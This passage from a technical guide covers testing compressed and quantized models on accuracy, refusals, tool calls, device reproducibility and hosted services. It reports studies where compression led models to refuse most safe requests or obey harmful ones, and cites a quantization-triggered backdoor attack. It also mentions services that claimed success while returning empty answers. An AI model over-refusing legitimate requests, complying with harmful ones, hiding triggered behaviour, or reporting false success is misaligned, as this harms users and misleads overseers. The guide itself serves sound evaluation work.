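| Extra-large | 0.031 | 0.062 |

With noise, the gap between the original and compressed models' scores doubled for the largest model and halved for the smallest. But noise also cut the smallest original's score from 0.405 to 0.165, which left much less room for a gap. Its 8-bit version kept 82% of the original's score on clean photographs and 80% with noise, so in relative terms it did no better. When the original's score falls this far, a tester should report the ratio along with the gap, and probably shouldn't use either model under those conditions.

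Karimov and colleagues also made half of the calibration photographs noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded. On photographs with medium noise, the extra-large 8-bit model's score rose from 0.340 to 0.362, but its score on clean photographs fell from 0.520 to 0.503. The four smaller models scored almost the same with either calibration set. More varied calibration data is worth trying, but it may not help.

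### Testing the crack detector under expected changes

The developer starts by listing the likely changes on this line, with help from the people who run it. Real photographs of each change are best, but simulated ones are cheaper and can cover changes that haven't happened yet.

| Expected change | Real photographs | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker lamps at night | The same parts under both sets of lamps | Darken the image and add noise |
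| Faster conveyor belt | A trial run at the higher speed | Add motion blur |
| Replacement camera | The same parts with both cameras | Change the colour and sharpness |
| Duller metal from a new supplier | Cracked samples from that supplier | Hard to do convincingly |

The developer should check a simulation against a few dozen real photographs. If darkening the images lowers the original model's recall by 3 points and real dim light lowers it by 9, the simulation is too mild. The developer also shouldn't train and test on the same simulation, since the model may have learned that particular effect.

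Both models then classify every set at the decision threshold the factory will use. The tester records the results for cracked and sound parts separately, because shadows in dim light could also cause more false alarms. The manufacturer could apply its 3-point tolerance to each condition and the 85% limit to the whole day's production, since the buyer judges whole deliveries.

Proving 85% recall in each of four conditions could take 820 cracked parts per condition. A plan that needs fewer parts is to test about 100 in each condition, look for large losses, and collect more only where the extra loss looks serious.

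If the compressed model uses fixed activation ranges, the developer should also build versions with different calibration data. The results for the invented detector might be:

| Calibration photographs | Recall, normal light | Recall, dim light | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light only | 88% | 70% | 9 points |
| Half normal, half dim | 87% | 77% | 1 point |

If the calibration photographs were the only change, most of the extra loss came from the ranges. The gap in dim light is still 4 points, so the new build fails the 3-point tolerance there. If the mixture had made no difference, the next options would have been more bits, training with altered photographs, or computing the ranges as the model runs, which worked for Santhoshkumar V's speech detectors.

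Singh found that accuracy can vary by several points between random calibration samples from a single source, so the developer should test several random samples of each mixture before concluding that the mixture improves accuracy.

Changing the calibration data can also affect one property of a model and not another. Bouguerra and colleagues calibrated models on each of three collections of captioned web photographs, and the average accuracy loss was about 6.5% each time. The models' confidence matched their accuracy much better after calibration on the most carefully selected collection. These collections probably differ from one another less than daytime photographs differ from night-time ones, so the result doesn't show that a factory can ignore lighting when it chooses calibration data.

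### Forecasting accuracy without labels

Photographs from new conditions are easy to collect, but labelling them takes an inspector's time. Measuring how often several models agree on unlabelled photographs can give an estimate of accuracy.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. On many shifts, the accuracies of different networks on familiar and unfamiliar data follow a straight line:

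z(accuracy on unfamiliar data) = a × z(accuracy on familiar data) + b

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line, with similar values of a and b. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can find a and b that way and use them to forecast accuracy.

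On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, for example, agreement gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs, 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy ones. The line fitted to labelled results gives 87.4%.

The best version of the method had an average error of about 2 points or less on seven of the ten reported shifts. The error was 3.9 points on one collection of new photographs for CIFAR-10's classes, 5.5 on images of cancer tissue, and 5.0 on the wildlife-camera photographs. On the last two, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. A developer can check whether agreement follows a line without labels, by plotting it for many pairs of models. If the points are scattered, the forecast is unreliable.

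The method needs at least three models, and more give a better line. The models can be separate networks or copies saved at different stages of a single training run. Such copies gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. Baek and colleagues didn't test an original paired with its compressed version. Such a pair is a poor basis for a forecast because the two models tend to make the same mistakes. In the dim-light test, the two crack detectors agree on 83 of the 100 cracked parts, but the compressed one finds only 70.

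Comparing all output probabilities, rather than just the top answers, can improve the forecast. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tried three such measures on corrupted CIFAR photographs. The best was the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. It gave the smallest error on 17 of the 22 shifts where agreement followed a line closely. Over all corruptions of CIFAR-10, however, agreement of top answers did better, with a median error of 8.05% against 10.15%.

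The lines also broke down as the networks' confidence stopped matching their accuracy. Compressed models are particularly at risk because rounding can cause this mismatch. Bouguerra and colleagues found that rounding increased the mismatch by 49% in models trained on unfiltered web data.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would be of little use to the factory, because it predicts overall accuracy, which barely depends on how many of the rare cracks a model finds.

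Even without labels, comparing the original and compressed models' answers puts a firm limit on how much their accuracies differ. If they disagree on 3% of photographs, their accuracies differ by at most 3 points, whatever the conditions. The limit is much weaker for recall on a rare class. If the models disagree on 30 of a day's 10,000 parts (0.3%), and those 30 are among 100 cracked parts, their recall could differ by 30 points. An inspector can find the true gap in the new conditions by checking those 30 parts, but measuring each model's recall still requires a labelled test.

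## Testing compressed language models on open-ended work

The crack detector chooses between two answers, so a tester can sort every mistake by class. A language model that drafts a letter, fixes a program or handles a complaint has no fixed list of answers, and two very different texts can both be right. It also writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it.

### One changed token can redirect the rest

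If compression changes the model's choice of token at 1% of positions, the chance that a 500-token answer stays identical is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Even switching between 16-bit number formats can change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in two such formats on the same hardware, always taking the most likely token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, and the rest of the text often diverged after a single token changed.

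Counting flips is useful for multiple-choice questions but not for whole texts, since nearly every text changes. Text similarity scores don't solve this problem. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, compared compressed versions of Llama 3.1 with the originals on a set of chat prompts. For the two larger sizes, word overlap averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and similarity of meaning averaged 0.96. But a reply that promises a €400 refund would probably score almost the same as one that promises €40. The tester has to check that the output does its job, for example that a program passes its tests or that the right customer gets the right refund.

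Long tasks also magnify small drops in reliability. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, calling external tools such as a database and reading the results. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes 82% of its tasks. At 98% per step, it finishes 67%. Real agents can do better because they can notice a failed step and retry, but retries can also hide damage from compression.

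### Scores for each kind of work

Open-ended work has no classes, but the tester can score each kind of work separately, since a compressed model can do well on one and badly on another. Migdał found that a 2-bit build of Qwen3.8 27B matched the full model at following instructions, scored a little lower on graduate-level science and did noticeably worse on multi-step computer work.

Languages need separate scores too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) averaged the effects of five quantization methods. English scores changed less than those in other languages on questions about harmful instructions and on a question-answering test for bias. On another bias test, English scores changed more than French ones. A team that tests only in English could easily miss damage that customers who use other languages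 will notice.

Some compression damage grows with input length. *WUSH-KV* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could find facts hidden in long texts with its working memory stored at 2-bit precision. Its accuracy was 97.4% at 4,000 tokens, close to the 16-bit version's, but 57.3% at 128,000. Models tend to do worse on longer inputs even without compression, so the tester needs the original model's score at each length for comparison.

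The last division is between requests the model should fulfil and requests it should refuse. For example, an online shop might have an assistant that answers customers and calls tools to look up orders and issue refunds. The shop might test it on 1,000 requests, including 100 it should refuse, such as a request to send a refund to a stranger's card.

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the 100 it should refuse | 95 | 80 |
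| Refused, of the 900 it should fulfil | 9 | 24 |
| Share of all requests refused | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Recall of refusals | 95% | 80% |
| Precision of refusals | 91% | 77% |

The compressed assistant has the same overall refusal rate, but it answers four times as many requests that it should refuse and turns away more honest customers. Both problems were much larger in a real model. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the working memory of Yi-1.5-9B to 2 bits. The model then refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused.

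### Careful compression often costs little

Kurtić and colleagues made the broadest case for compression, with more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They tested 8-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers for both weights and activations, and 4-bit integers for the weights only. The table gives some of their scores.

| Model | Hard academic tests | Programming (HumanEval+) | Chat win rate | Long inputs |
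|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 27.6 | 60.7 | 25.8 | 82.8 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point | 27.9 | 61.3 | 26.8 | 82.8 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 26.5 | 59.1 | 24.0 | 81.1 |
| 70B, original | 41.7 | 74.8 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| 70B, 8-bit floating point | 41.7 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 83.0 |
| 70B, 4-bit weights | 40.6 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 82.2 |

They call the 8-bit floating-point format effectively lossless. The 8-bit integer versions lost 1% to 3% per task on average, and the 4-bit versions did about as well as those.

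The result depends on how carefully the model is compressed. An earlier study found that the 405B model lost 10 points on the harder academic tests when compressed to 8-bit integers. Kurtić and colleagues cut the loss to 0.7 points with better settings. At 4 bits, calibrating on random tokens made the models worse, so they used real text. They worked for Red Hat, which develops compression software, so they had both the skill to get a good result and an interest in getting one. They note that they didn't study compressed working memory or multilingual tasks in depth.

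Migdał's test in August 2026 had similar results for a newer model. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B matched the full model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 while taking up 17 GB instead of 55 GB. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so a score of 70% has a 95% confidence interval about 19 points wide, and the test could have missed a modest loss. On the tasks that both solved, the 2-bit version needed about as many turns as the full model but wrote about a quarter more text.

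Letting the 1-bit builds reason for longer lowered their near-chance science scores further, because they more often used up their token allowance and returned an empty answer.

### Damage that the usual scores miss

Good scores on knowledge and programming tests don't guarantee that a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks, with people judging some of the answers. Both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training could make the models less safe. No method was consistently best across benchmarks, bit widths and models.

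*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a study by Kadadekar in which the refusal rate changed by up to 57 points in builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, or with 2 or 3 bits, but by no more than 3 points in any build in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp. Kaya also cites work showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized, so it is worth testing the safety of a compressed file from an unknown source even if the original passed.

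Stereotypes are harder to test for because they tend to appear in longer answers. In the opinion article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) reports that compressed models included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers, in all eight languages he tested. The same models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests.

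The share of stereotyped answers stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels, so compression probably causes little of the stereotyping. Ferrara (2026) is more cautious about this conclusion in *QuantiBias*, which tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Bonsai-27B, a model trained to work with 1-bit weights. In one task, each model was asked to continue an article whose opening contained a stereotype. The uncompressed Qwen model challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers.

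Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of such rebuttals changed by less than 5 percentage points. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points. The 1-bit model endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the uncompressed Qwen model it was made from. Ferrara tested no build between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so where the damage starts is unknown.

One Qwen build, at 2.79 bits, passed all the short safety checks, but 26% of its articles only repeated the opening. Ferrara used two language models as judges, and he added a rule to exclude these repeated openings after one judge counted 55 of them as endorsements. The only human check was one annotator's review of 80 answers, so the differences between builds are more reliable than the percentages.

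Ferrara argues that evaluations should name the precision and configuration they tested, and include open-ended answers in more than one language. His results make retesting for stereotypes most urgent below 3 bits, but naming the configuration takes almost no effort and is worthwhile at any precision. The record should give the measured bits per weight, because some layers stay at higher precision. The builds labeled "3-bit" in his study stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. The study's measurements don't support the opinion article's claim that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

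### Agents that recover from their own mistakes

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, the closest published work to the invented shop's case. Each agent talked to a simulated customer and called tools to solve a problem with a phone or an order. The benchmark allowed ten failed tool calls per conversation. The researchers ran 114 tasks four times in each setting, and no agent's final score changed significantly at 4 bits. The table shows the setting with the most hidden damage, Gemma-4-31B on phone problems.

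| | Original | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations ended by too many failures, of 456 | 5 | 46 |

The agent made more mistakes but usually had enough attempts left to fix them. When Jang and colleagues counted only the tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They calculated this from the finished conversations and didn't rerun the agents with a lower limit.

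The original model had also wrongly used nearly all the tool names that the 4-bit agent wrongly used, and most were real actions that only the customer could take, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The score-gap rule would predict this, since rounding changes close decisions and an original that sometimes picks the wrong tool must have many of them. Qwen3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at 16 bits (0.38% of calls) and hardly more at 4 bits (0.47%). A high error rate in the original is a warning, but it does not guarantee a large increase after compression. A smaller Gemma model started at 19.3% and rose only to 23.0%, a difference that could be chance.

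Compression can also change how a programming agent works without clearly changing its score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models 115 competition problems, three times each, and a tool for running code. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 27 of its 345 attempts, 17 of them without using the tool. A 4-bit version succeeded in 25 and used the tool every time. On a system without the tool, the 4-bit version would probably lose far more than two solutions.

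Mehboob and colleagues detected no significant loss of accuracy in any model, but this is weak evidence that 4 bits are safe. The best model solved only 14% of the problems, so scores had little room to fall. The 32B model's solutions still dropped from 48 to 37, with a p-value of 0.051 when the researchers treated each problem as one unit.

### The KV cache

An operator can also choose to compress a language model's *KV cache* (for keys and values) when starting the server, and a test of the model file can miss this. The cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to compute them again as it writes, and it grows with the length of the conversation. For Qwen3.8 27B, Migdał measured about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens at 16 bits. Twenty simultaneous conversations of that length would need 46 GB, nearly three times the size of the 4-bit weights. *UltraQuant*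 (2026) describes the same memory problem in long-running agents, which have to keep instructions, documents and past steps in memory.

Servers can save memory by storing the cache in 8 bits or fewer. This doesn't change the weights, so two companies can use the same file and still give their users models that behave differently. Migdał and Jang and colleagues kept the cache at 16 bits, so their results don't cover the effects of compressing it.

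Xu and colleagues tested the effect on eleven models. For each model, they counted the harmful requests that it refused with a 16-bit cache but obeyed with a compressed one.

- Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.
- Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits. Its perplexity had already exploded at 6 bits, so an ordinary check would have caught this one.
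- Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

No bit width was safe for every model. With the vLLM server's real 8-bit caches, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals in one number format and 7.1% in the other. With a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced steps, it lost only 0.2%, so testing with a simulated cache isn't enough.

The cause resembles the example at the start, where an activation of 153.0 wiped out its smaller neighbours. A few channels in the cache have very large values, which set the rounding step for the rest. In some models, the small values lost to rounding are the ones that lead to a refusal. Perplexity averages over all the model's predictions, so this loss barely changes it.

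Xu and colleagues find the most sensitive layer by compressing one layer at a time. They then use about 20 prompts to test whether giving each channel its own scale restores the refusals lost to compression. If it does, giving separate scales to smaller groups of channels usually helps, unless the damage is spread over many layers. Otherwise, the operator can leave the sensitive layers at 16 bits. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits cut its lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and added 7% to the compressed cache. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card.

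Long conversations can make cache errors worse. *SemKV* (2026) reports a small but statistically significant loss in multi-turn conversations, mostly in the task that relied on the model's own earlier answers. This fits the idea that slightly worse answers become part of the input for later ones. But when Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of filler before harmful requests, they found no consistent increase in damage to refusals. Long-term memory and refusals therefore need separate tests.

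Server settings can also matter for ordinary work. The blog Desigeek ran one 8-bit file of Qwen3.6-27B on 34 programming exercises, changing only the cache setting. Given two attempts at each exercise, the model solved 26 with the standard cache, 25 with an uncalibrated 8-bit cache and 29 with a calibrated one. The blog recommends calibration, but the standard setup had apparently solved 29 in an earlier run, so the differences from the standard cache are no larger than the variation between runs.

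### When 4 bits are enough

Bits, model size, method and task explain most of the differences between good and bad results, and the number of bits matters most. Judging by file size, Migdał's builds of Qwen3.8 27B labelled 4, 2 and 1 bit stored about 4.9, 3.1 and 1.8 bits per weight. The first matched the full model, the second was somewhat worse and the third was useless. Ferrara found little change at 4.0 bits and above, but rebuttals collapsed at 2.8 and below. For models of about 30 billion weights, serious losses therefore seem to start near 3 bits.

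Smaller models tend to lose more when compressed. In tests of reasoning models by Kurtić and colleagues, the 4-bit versions lost 0.5% of the original's average score at 32 billion weights and 6.5% at 1.5 billion. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models of 7 to 11 billion weights on Polish tasks that needed tools with English names. All three collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit versions, and the largest fell from 48 completed tasks to 3, out of 67. But size doesn't reliably predict tool errors, since the 31B Gemma model did much worse at 4 bits while a 9B Qwen model didn't.

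The choice of quantization method can matter as much as an extra bit of precision. Kurtić and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B made with GPTQ and AWQ scored almost the same on academic tests, but the GPTQ version solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems and the AWQ version 63.0%. Their careful calibration of GPTQ may help explain why their models held up while some GPTQ and AWQ builds in the study that Kaya cites changed their refusals so much, but nobody has compared the two sets of builds directly.

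Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the tasks tested. Kurtić and colleagues measured ability and found that compressing to 4 bits reduced it only slightly. Refusals and the choice between similar tools can depend on much smaller score gaps. A developer can reasonably start from 4-bit weights for a model of 20 billion weights or more, but shouldn't assume that refusals or tool calls still work as they did before compression.

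### A test plan for a support assistant

The invented shop wants to use 4-bit weights and perhaps an 8-bit cache. It records the weight file and the server software, as for any build, and then fixes the other settings that could change the answers:

- the cache format and its calibration
- the chat template and the list of tools
- whether the model reasons before answering
- the longest conversation and the number of failed calls allowed

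The reasoning setting belongs on the list because its effect can vary by model. In Ferrara's tests, it lowered the share of answers endorsing a stereotype by 9.5 to 15.1 percentage points for Qwen and by at most 1.8 points for Gemma.

The shop then collects real customer requests and sorts them by task, language and length. If the two models disagree on 12% of tasks and the tolerated loss is 5 points, Singh's formula gives about 300 tasks. Each group with its own loss limit needs that many. Running each task several times reduces noise but doesn't replace new tasks, because every run of a task shares that task's difficulty.

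Both models talk to the same simulated customer, which runs on an uncompressed model, and use a copy of the shop's database. A task counts as completed if the database ends up in the right state. The test should cover several wordings of the system prompt. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit models when tools failed temporarily. For one Qwen model, the 8-bit version's advantage over the 4-bit version ranged from −50 to +35 points across five prompts.

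Both models must also be tested on the same tasks. Under one prompt, Hu first scored each version of a Llama model only on the tasks that version could do when the tools worked, and the 4-bit version was 17.5 points ahead. On the full set of tasks, it was 28.3 points behind.

Someone should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before trusting the total scores. Prejzner's scorer at first rejected correct calculations because the model had rounded an intermediate value. Until he fixed this, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits instead of between 3 and 2. He also found correct answers rejected because the model returned a number where the scorer required text.

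The results for the shop might be:

| | Original | 4-bit weights, 16-bit cache | 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 86% | 85% | 84% | At least 81% |
| Completed with at most 2 failed calls | 84% | 76% | 75% | At least 79% |
| Calls to tools that don't exist | 1.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | At most 2% |
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 95% | 94% | 80% | At least 92% |
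| Refused, of requests it should fulfil | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.7% | At most 2% |

If the shop looked only at completed tasks, it would accept both builds. The cache causes the missed refusals, so the shop can keep it at 16 bits or protect the sensitive layers. The shop also needs to test more than 100 requests that the assistant should refuse, since 94 refusals out of 100 are consistent with a true refusal rate from about 88% to 97%.

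The weights cause the tool errors. The server can restrict the tool name to the shop's actual list, so the assistant can't call a tool that doesn't exist, although it could still choose the wrong one. Jang and colleagues tried a lighter remedy, a prompt that gave the agent its list of tools after each failed call and asked it to correct the mistake. In the damaged 4-bit model, calls to nonexistent tools fell from 1,646 to 82, and completed tasks rose from 65.4% to 71.3%. The same prompt seemed to slightly harm some other models, so the shop should treat a model with the prompt added as a new build and run the whole plan again on fresh tasks.

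## Checking the model where it runs and after release

A compressed model can pass every test on the developer's machine and still do worse on the phone, camera or rented server where people use it, because a working file can give different answers on different machines. A broken file fails everywhere. For example, an outside reader reproduced one of Patodiya's failures on a machine without a graphics card.

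### One file, different answers

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several computers and compared the outputs for the same 1,000 photographs. The scales were fixed in the file, so only the arithmetic routines could differ.

| Pair of machines | Same 8-bit routine? | 32-bit answers that match | 8-bit answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson processor, Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
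| i.MX8M board, Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
| Jetson graphics chip, Jetson processor | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, desktop PC | No | 1,000 | 958 |

The whole-number additions inside a layer are exact on every machine, but the software must then scale each sum back to 8 bits, and the routines round differently when they do. The changed answers roughly cancelled out, so accuracy would not have revealed them. They matter in a car with two different computers that check each other, because the two would disagree on about one photograph in 25 even though neither was faulty. Shin tried restricting the scales to powers of two, which had worked for two routines on a single graphics chip, but agreement between the Pi and the PC fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on the rounding.

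ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes and has many near-ties, so a two-class crack detector would probably change its answers less often. Scores can also stay nearly the same on another device. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) copied small language models for ten tasks from a server to a OnePlus 15 phone. On the phone's main processor, eight of the ten scores changed by no more than 0.0014. The largest change, 0.016, was in spam detection, where the score is the F1 of the spam class alone and a few messages near the threshold can shift it. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), running text classifiers on a different device changed far fewer of their answers than rounding to 8 bits did, though that comparison covered only one graphics card and one processor.

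Larger losses occur when a chip maker's software quantizes the model again. When Shin sent an 8-bit ResNet-50 to a Qualcomm phone chip, the software ignored the file's scales and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran without reporting an error. Qualcomm's own quantization tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%. The compiler for a DEEPX chip rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because a model that doesn't compile can't be released.

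Results also differ between phone programs. Li and colleagues converted one fine-tuned model with 360 million weights into 4-bit files for two of them. On sorting requests into 151 types, the llama.cpp file scored 0.767 and the default MNN file scored 0.659, though a better MNN recipe reached 0.747. The developer therefore has to test the file that the device will load, after the last conversion step. Simulating the chip gives only an estimate. The speech recognizer in *I-Parakeet* (2026) had a word error rate of 4.97% on a phone and 5.32% in simulation, because the chip calculates one function from a stored table.

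### Replaying stored inputs on the device

Faults in the software that prepares the input can do more damage than quantization. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) put one fault at a time into phone apps that classify photographs.

| Fault | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different resizing method | 1 to 3 points |
| Red and blue swapped | 7 to 19 points |
| Pixel values scaled to the wrong range | Up to 20 points |
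| Photograph turned by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 points |

None of these faults causes an error message. With the wrong pixel range, the network receives what looks like a washed-out photograph and still gets many answers right. Even choosing one ordinary way of resizing and cropping over another lowered the score of Shin's model by 1.07 points, about nine times the drop from quantization.

To find such faults, Qiu and colleagues have the app read stored photographs in place of the camera's, and compare each step with a version known to be correct. For the invented crack detector, the manufacturer would:

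1. save a few hundred raw photographs on the developer's machine, with the numbers that enter the first layer, each layer's activations and the final scores
2. run the same raw photographs on the conveyor computer
3. compare the saved numbers in the order in which the software calculates them
4. repeat the whole per-class test on the conveyor computer
5. photograph some of the test parts again with the factory's own camera

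A difference at the first layer points to the image preparation, and a sudden jump in error at a later layer points to that layer's routine. Qiu and colleagues used this method to find a faulty routine in an 8-bit MobileNetV2 that gave useless answers on a phone. The error jumped at the second layer, and the model worked again with the slow reference routines. Those took 21.7 seconds per photograph instead of 0.1, so they were useful only for finding the fault.

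A 32-bit version is also worth replaying if the device can hold it. If the 32-bit answers match the developer's but the 8-bit answers don't, the difference probably comes from the 8-bit arithmetic rather than the input preparation. The conveyor computer cannot hold the original crack detector, so the manufacturer has to rely on the first-layer comparison.

The per-class test takes about an hour and a half on the device, at half a second for each of the 820 cracked and 9,900 sound photographs. It should use exactly the same photographs as the earlier test. In Shin's work, a 1,000-image subset of ImageNet gave accuracies 9.8 points too high on average and reversed the direction of three quantization effects.

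### Whether the speed and memory gains are real

Rounding to 8 bits can make a model slower. Shin timed ResNet-50 on four processors with the same software.

| Processor | 32-bit | 8-bit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 38.5 ms | 18.2 ms | 2.1 times as fast |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 145.0 ms | 79.1 ms | 1.8 times as fast |
| Desktop Core i9 | 9.3 ms | 16.3 ms | 1.8 times as slow |
| i.MX8M board | 680 ms | 1,123 ms | 1.7 times as slow |

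The Jetson and the Raspberry Pi have an instruction that multiplies and adds several 8-bit numbers at once. The other two lack it, so rescaling adds more work than the 8-bit arithmetic saves.

A model can also run on the wrong chip without anyone noticing, so the tester should log which chip did the work. One of Shin's computers listed its graphics chip as available, but because a library was missing, the work ran on the main processor, and each answer took 11.83 ms instead of 0.41 ms. Moving data can also slow a model down. In *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025), a file with layers of different precision ran more slowly because the phone had to move data between chips at every change of precision. On a plug-in accelerator, Shin's object detector needed slightly less computation than the classifier but ran 26 times slower, because it had about 1,400 times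 more output to move.

File size is a poor guide to how much memory a model will use. On a Galaxy S23's graphics chip, llama.cpp typically used 2.8 times the size of the model file. Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of model, precision, software and chip on four phones, and 76 didn't run. The size of the weights would have predicted only 35 of those failures. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full specifications and asked it to choose a combination for each of 60 sets of limits. Its choices broke the limits in 60% of the hard cases, so it is hard to avoid measuring on the device.

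They measured each model on a cool, idle phone, which makes the results look better than they would in normal use. The manufacturer should time the detector after it has run for several hours alongside the factory's other software. It should look at the slowest answers as well as the average, because a part that passes before the model answers is effectively unchecked.

The gains can be large when the whole model suits the chip. The speech recognizer in *I-Parakeet* ran 7.5 times as fast as a 16-bit version on the phone's main processor and used 60% less peak memory, but its word errors rose by 1.21 points. Storing only the weights in 8 bits did not make the model run faster on the main processor.

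### Comparing hosted services

A customer of a hosted language model can't replay activations because the service returns only text, but they can compare its scores with those of other services. In Moustafa's September comparison, DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on science questions and 81% on tool use, while DigitalOcean scored 75% and 58% with the same weights. Most other services scored within a few points of DeepSeek on science and 5 to 7 points lower on tool use.

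Precision explains little of this. Services that declared 4 bits scored about as well as those that declared 8. Of the three with the lowest science scores, one declared 4 bits, one declared 8 and one, DigitalOcean, declared nothing. Moustafa found several other faults that could lower a score:

- Some services accepted images but never passed them to the model.
- Some ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. DigitalOcean was one, but so was GMICloud, which scored 89% and 76%, so this alone doesn't explain DigitalOcean's results.
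- Some returned a tool call as ordinary text, so the customer's program never ran it.
- Some reported success and returned an empty answer.

The open-source program vLLM had faults of this kind when running Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer sent 4,000 test requests to a fresh installation and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, turned empty messages into stray text, and discarded tool calls whose labels had a slightly unexpected format. None of these faults was in the model's weights. After fixes, 1,007 of the installation's 1,325 tool calls were valid. Some of the invalid calls named tools that weren't in the request, which Moonshot's service prevents by restricting the model's choices.

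A cheaper service can also cost more per correct answer. In August 2026, collectgarbage gave 30 hard mathematics problems, three times each, to three services that run the model GLM 5.2. Z.AI, which made the model, served it at its original 8 bits.

| Service | Bits | Listed price of output, against Z.AI | Solved, of 90 | Cost per solved problem, against Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | 8 | | 88 | |
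| DeepInfra | 4 | 32% lower | 82 | 11% higher |
| Parasail | 4 | Same | 85 | 40% higher |

The size of the extra cost is uncertain. Two answers that reached the 65,536-token limit account for 95% of Parasail's increase. All five answers that reached the limit came from the 4-bit services, but with so few, the difference could be chance. The test also favours Z.AI's service, because it used problems that service had already solved once. The evidence that the 4-bit services wrote 6% to 7% more text is stronger. The same test showed no clear increase in length for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its maker trained to run at 4 bits. Buyers can divide their bill by the number of correct answers on their own tasks, and should set the token limit knowing that they will pay for every token of a runaway answer up to that limit.

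### The Kimi Vendor Verifier and model equality testing

Moonshot AI built its own test of other companies' services. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the first version as a way to choose a service by performance as well as cost and speed. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a service and compares the tool calls, and the reason each answer ended, with those from Moonshot's service. If Moonshot's service called a tool on 100 prompts and another service called one on 80 of those and on 20 other prompts, the other service would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 80%. The fixed vLLM installation reached a recall of 85% and a precision of 82%.

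The current Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6, has six parts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the purpose of each:

- A preliminary check confirms that the service enforces the right settings. Wrong settings had caused many of the odd scores that users reported.
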